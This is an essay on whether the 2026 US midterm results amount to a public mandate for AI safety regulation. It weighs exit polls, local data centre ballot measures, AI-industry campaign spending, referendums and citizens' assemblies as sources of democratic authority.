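Politicians who claim a public mandate are saying that voters have already authorised a policy, so anyone who blocks it is defying the public. Some Democrats began making that claim about AI on November 3, 2026, the night their party won both chambers of Congress. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that some members saw a mandate to use their new committee chairmanships against the technology companies. If those members are right, legislators now have the assurance they previously lacked that voters consider AI when casting their ballots.

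### Reading a policy into a vote

The American political theorist Robert Dahl thought that almost all claims to an electoral mandate were unfounded. His 1990 article *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* traced them to Andrew Jackson, who claimed that winning the presidency gave him the people's authority for his policies. Dahl argued that a vote for a candidate shows only that the voter preferred that candidate to the others. The voter may have been thinking about prices, the candidate's character or a lifelong party loyalty, and the ballot doesn't record which. Before pollsters began to survey voters systematically around 1940, nobody could check why people had voted as they did.

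A candidate can win comfortably even if most voters oppose each of their policies when asked about it separately. In the hypothetical election below, candidate A promises AI audits, lower taxes and tighter immigration rules, and candidate B opposes all three. Each group votes for whichever candidate it agrees with on more issues.

| Share of voters | Agrees on audits with | Agrees on taxes with | Agrees on immigration with | Votes for |
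|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | A | B | A |
| 20% | A | B | A | A |
| 20% | B | A | A | A |
| 40% | B | B | B | B |
| **Support for A** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** | **60%** |

Candidate A wins by 20 points and announces a mandate for audits that 60% of voters oppose.

In reality, surveys find that large majorities of both parties' supporters favor AI safety rules. But the Democrats' victory adds no evidence of this support beyond the surveys, because the same majorities would have existed if the Republicans had won.

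Congress can act without a mandate even if Dahl's objection is right. A Congress that voters elected because of inflation has the same legal power to pass an audit law as one they elected because of AI, and probably much the same moral legitimacy. But it can't fairly tell opponents that the public has already settled the matter.

*Mandate Politics* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2006) studies what politicians believed voters meant, rather than what voters actually meant. It identifies three American elections since the Second World War, in 1964, 1980 and 1994, after which journalists and politicians of both parties broadly agreed that voters had sent a message. Members of Congress then shifted their votes toward the supposed message and later drifted back to their earlier voting patterns, but the laws passed in between often lasted.

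The 1994 election most resembles that of 2026, since in both years the party opposing the president took both chambers. Republicans had campaigned on a list of bills called the Contract with America, which most voters told pollsters they had never heard of. The House still passed nearly all of it within 100 days, but much of it then stalled in the Senate or met President Clinton's veto. So members of Congress can act on a mandate that voters hardly knew they were giving, though a president who rejects that mandate may not go along.

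### Why 56% and 1% can both be right

The case for an AI mandate rests mainly on an exit poll of almost 80,000 voters, in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That was the lowest figure among the five issues voters rated this way. *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026), a conservative analysis in Townhall, gives the others as 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war with Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement.

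Those figures add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. For the cost of living, 89% did, so at least 45 of the 56 percentage points for AI came from people who said the same about prices. The gap would probably be wider if the pollsters had counted only "crucial" answers. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026) report in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* that more than half of voters called corruption "crucial".

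Results look very different when people have to choose one issue. Voters in the exit poll also picked their single most important issue from a list (CBS News, 2026). *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (Estado de Minas, 2026) names six of the answers, none of them AI, although AI may not have been on the list. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI ranked last in a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote. *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (Infobae, 2026) describes a September New York Times and Siena poll that put the figure below 1%.

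Two surveys from the weeks before the election used longer lists, and their results fall between these extremes. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) ranks AI 11th of 16 issues. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres ranked 10th of 11, ahead of only climate change. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

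| Poll | What voters had to do | Result for AI | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit poll (Townhall) | Rate each of five issues | 56% crucial or major | Corruption, 90% |
| Exit poll (Estado de Minas) | Pick one issue | Not among those reported | Economy, 39% |
| Pew Research Center | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% very important | Economy, 84% |
| Gallup (UA.News) | Rate each of 11 issues | 10th place | Economy and healthcare, 50% extremely important |
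| New York Times and Siena (Infobae) | Name one issue | Under 1% | Economy |
| Cygnal (Mills) | Say what drove their vote | 1% | Not given |

Rating questions exaggerate salience because respondents can call as many issues important as they like. Single-choice questions understate it because someone who ranks AI second counts the same as someone who never thinks about it. Neither measures how many people would switch their vote over AI, which is what a legislator wants to know. Even 1% could matter in a tight race. If 3,000 of a district's 300,000 voters moved from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 6,000 votes.

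The exit poll's wording weakens claims of a mandate in two further ways. It combines AI and data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill gives the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. It also doesn't distinguish support from opposition, so someone who voted for a candidate because a data centre would bring jobs could also call the issue a crucial factor.

The Cato Institute's state-level figures make me-too answers look likely. In Ohio, which had more data centre measures on the ballot than any other state, 55% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 53% in Mississippi. If the question measured how much the issue weighed on people's votes, Ohio should have stood out.

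### What the data centre votes decided

The side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres, held across 10 states. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of large developments. The margins were often very wide. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports 80% support for a limit in Trenton and 87% for restrictions in Perry.

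Some of the measures only expressed opposition to data centres. Others were binding rules with something at stake, which makes them better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. Ohio's Chamber of Commerce warned that communities would lose investment, jobs and tax revenue, and voters restricted data centres anyway. But they were voting on land and electricity. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) finds that the most common measure was a cap on power demand, typically 25 megawatts, and that others required local consent or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. None of these rules makes a model safer. A developer that can't build in Trenton can train the same model in another state or country without changing its safeguards.

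Voters' reasons were mostly local as well. Ohioans who spoke to WVXU raised electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. In the New York Times and Siena poll, nearly a third of people who opposed data centres cited climate change, the most common reason, and 18% mentioned a general distrust of AI. The poll did not ask about AI safety. Blocking a data centre may also keep a household's bills down, whereas a safety mandate such as an audit law may raise the price of a subscription.

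One could reasonably argue that the votes were still about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) connects voters' views of data centres with their views of AI more broadly. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. Most people can't vote on how OpenAI tests its models, so some probably used a local ballot measure to object because it may be the only chance they get. That would support a claim that the public wants somebody to restrain the industry, but it wouldn't show whether people would choose audits, cheaper electricity or a ban.

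The 41 places weren't a random sample either, since organisers pick communities where they expect to win. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, was wary of treating the opposition as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

### What the AI money bought

Two networks of campaign groups opposed each other over AI in the midterms. Public First wants stricter rules. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which was published before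 two of the races were decided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Spent** | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| **Candidates for Congress backed** | 17 | 48 |
| **Elected** | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |
| **Costly defeat** | $15 million for Alex Bores in New York | Over $4.1 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina |

Both sides claimed success, but their win percentages aren't comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help, while Public First took on harder races. In the best-known contest, the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan, Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and he lost. Voters may have punished Graham for taking AI money when he lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18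 points, but Republicans were also losing across the country.

The general election was hardly a test of either network. According to an Intercept analysis from the week before the vote, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A small number of committed party voters decide primaries, so winning one is a narrow basis for speaking for the public.

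Defeated incumbents are equally doubtful evidence of a mandate. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were "boosters" of AI on the magazine's scorecard. This would be evidence that voters punished support for AI if boosters were much rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats. But Republicans in Congress tended to support data centres, so heavy losses for the party would include many boosters even if AI had not influenced anyone's vote.

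Candidates also don't always side with the donors who back them. Leading the Future was a major backer of Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who then called for federal guardrails. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. The clearest change is that Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, will enter the House in January with Public First's help. They can write AI amendments and persuade colleagues whether or not voters elected them for that purpose.

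If a campaigner cites Public First's wins as a public mandate, opponents can easily attack the claim because Anthropic helped fund those wins and would be subject to the rules. Americans already suspect that AI companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

### People who agree and stay at home

People who support AI rules take political action much less often than campaigners assume. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 about automation and jobs rather than safety. Some respondents first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, and others read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a Change.org petition.

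Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The statements then had these effects, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |

The pessimistic statement made people want more regulation but didn't make them more willing to act. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed some of the same people again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

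About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Part of that drop is ordinary inconvenience, since the link appeared at the end of the survey. Still, the 3% is a better guide than the 43% for a legislator deciding whether to fear voters on AI.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have had good reason to leave AI alone, because raising it doesn't mobilise anyone and nobody knows yet who the long-term winners and losers will be. The 2026 campaign made that conclusion partly out of date. Candidates and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. In the Pew Research Center survey, 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who support data centres nearby and 8% liked them. Data centres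 gave politicians a part of AI with a location, an owner and an effect on electricity bills. A model's security standard has none of those features, so politicians may still have little reason to raise it, even while data centres decide elections.

How members of Congress interpret the November election therefore matters more than what voters meant. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. If most members think so, some are likely to vote for stricter AI rules in early 2027 than their records suggest. But politicians of both parties seem to agree instead that voters were angry about prices and corruption. Such a mandate would most naturally lead to hearings on data centre tax breaks and to rules about who pays for the power grid. Supporters of model audits would have to tie their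 bill to that anger over prices and corruption quickly, because the effect found by Grossback, Peterson and Stimson is temporary.

### Asking voters directly

A referendum avoids Dahl's objection because voters decide on a single law. Switzerland has held two referendums on climate policy in recent years, with opposite results.

In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a revised CO2 law. It would have raised the maximum charge on heating fuel from 120 to 210 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide, added 30 to 120 francs to the price of an airline ticket and allowed fuel importers to add up to 12 centimes to a litre of petrol. Voters rejected it even though much of the money would have gone back to residents, which is consistent with other research on rebates. In June 2023, 59.1% accepted a climate law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050. It offered 2 billion francs over ten years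 to replace heating systems and 1.2 billion over six years for new technology in industry, and imposed no new charges or bans.

The second law costs about 400 million francs a year while both its programmes run, or roughly 180 francs for a family of four if every resident paid an equal share. The government had estimated that the 2021 law would cost such a family around 100 francs a year. Voters accepted the more expensive law, which was paid for from the federal budget, after rejecting one whose cost they would have noticed at the petrol pump.

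The two votes differ in other ways too. By 2023, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made dependence on imported gas look dangerous. The 2021 ballot also included two proposals to restrict pesticides, which brought out rural voters who disliked all three proposals. Turnout was about 60% in 2021 and 42% in 2023. Given these differences, the contrast fits the idea that visible charges lose votes but can't prove that they do.

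Putting the cost on a few rich people doesn't guarantee success either. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs to fund climate policy, though hardly any of them would have owed it. Opponents had warned that wealthy families would leave and the country would lose their taxes, much as Californian businesses warned that AI developers would leave the state. An AI mandate that imposes costs only on the largest companies could lose a referendum in the same way.

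The United States has no national referendum, but about half of the states let citizens put laws on the ballot. A state vote on compulsory audits would be far better evidence of a public mandate than the data centre measures, particularly if the ballot paper included an estimate of the cost. It would also make the law's details hard to change. In California, the legislature can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it, and an AI law with a computing threshold might need amending within two years. Congress could still preempt the state law.

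### Asking a few voters to study the question

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence over several weekends and then vote on recommendations. Unlike an election or a referendum, it shows what people think after they have had time to learn what a policy costs. Its influence on the law depends almost entirely on what politicians do with its recommendations.

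Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a judge as its chair. Parliament asked it to consider the constitution's Eighth Amendment, which since 1983 had given a foetus a right to life equal to the mother's and so prevented nearly all abortions. The recommendations passed through four stages:

1. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted said that the amendment should not stay as it was, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, within time limits.
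2. A committee of members of parliament examined the recommendations and, that December, proposed repeal and access on request up to 12 weeks.
3. The government published an outline of the law it would pass, and in May 2018 voters approved repeal by 66.4%.
4. Parliament passed the law in December 2018, and services began the next month.

The assembly's verdict was close to the public's, which is reassuring about the method. It is less clear how much the assembly changed public opinion, since about three quarters of voters told an exit poll they had always known how they would vote. Its main effect was probably on politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades and had expected the country to be more conservative.

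France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had a much broader task. President Macron created it after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, and asked 150 citizens how to fairly cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly for adoption as regulations. In June 2020 they gave him 149 proposals. He rejected three within days, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

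Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the rest. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours. The law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice ended three routes. A proposal to put the environment into the constitution needed a referendum, but none was held because the two chambers couldn't agree on the wording. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged, while the government said it had taken up most of them. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

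Both assemblies did what politicians had asked of them. The Irish assembly answered a question that could go on a ballot paper, the constitution required a referendum anyway, and the change cost few voters money. The French assembly produced a long list of measures, each of which would cost some group money, backed only by a president's promise. British ministers similarly accepted the targets the Climate Change Committee recommended but resisted the measures. The French members seem to have doubted that the public would follow them. They asked for referendums on constitutional changes and on a crime of "ecocide", but not on the measures that would cost people most.

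An assembly's approval doesn't guarantee that voters will accept what the government does next, either. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments, one on the family and one on care. Both came from the work of a later assembly, but the government had written its own, weaker version of the care clause.

### Citizens' panels on AI

No legislature appears to have asked a citizens' assembly to weigh the cost of safety rules for frontier AI. The closest example is a pair of citizens' juries that British health researchers and the UK's data protection regulator organised in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and considered whether they would accept a less accurate AI system if it could explain its decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

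The jurors' answers depended on the use. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they generally preferred accuracy, since more patients would die with a less accurate system. For choosing job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders, they valued an explanation at least as highly. The regulator drew on the juries for guidance that it published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The guidance tells organisations to fit explanations to the context, but it isn't binding, and the juries didn't lead to a law. The juries do suggest that people can distinguish between uses of AI, which most opinion polls don't let them do, and that they will give up a safeguard when someone shows them a patient it would harm.

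In 2024 Belgium, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI. They produced a statement of principles for European policy. The EU's governments and Parliament had already agreed on the AI Act, so the panel could at most influence how officials carried it out.

A frontier AI assembly would face a harder problem than either group did. Its members would need to know what a compulsory six-week review costs, and plausible estimates differ a hundredfold. Experts also disagree about how large the danger is. Whoever chose the witnesses could bias the result, so both the companies and their critics would need a say in choosing them. The assembly could still answer questions that experts can't, such as how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

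### What each route can authorise

| Route | What it can authorise | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning an election** | Passing any constitutional law, including a costly AI mandate | The claim that voters chose that law |
| **A mandate politicians believe in** | Nothing in the moral sense, though it can supply votes for some months | A law that has to survive after the belief fades |
| **A local data centre vote** | Limits on building in that place | Rules about how companies test or release models |
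| **A referendum on a published law** | That law, at the cost voters were told about | Later and dearer versions of it |
| **A citizens' assembly** | A recommendation that deserves a public answer | Any duty on people who took no part |

The last row needs some defence, because supporters of assemblies often describe them as the public in miniature. Even a perfectly random group of 100 that split 60 to 40 would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and real assemblies aren't perfectly random, since most people who receive an invitation decline it. More importantly, the rest of the public didn't choose the members and can't remove them, so a citizen who disagrees with an assembly has the same reason to reject its authority as one who disagrees with an expert panel.

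A referendum provides a stronger mandate than any of the other sources, but only over the people who could vote in it. If a safety rule delayed an American model, people in India and Brazil would also have to wait for it, and a model that escaped could do damage in either country. Americans could vote to accept a rule's burdens for themselves, but they would also impose them on people who had no vote, much as Stockholm's voters imposed a congestion charge on commuters from the suburbs.

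In the United States, a federal AI safety rule would probably have the strongest claim to a public mandate if it went through both an assembly and an ordinary vote in Congress. The assembly would consider two or three published versions of a bill, each with estimates of its cost and delay. Congress would have to respond publicly to the assembly's recommendation and then hold a recorded vote. Voters who disliked the result would know which members to vote out, because members could not attribute the decision to the assembly or the 2026 election.
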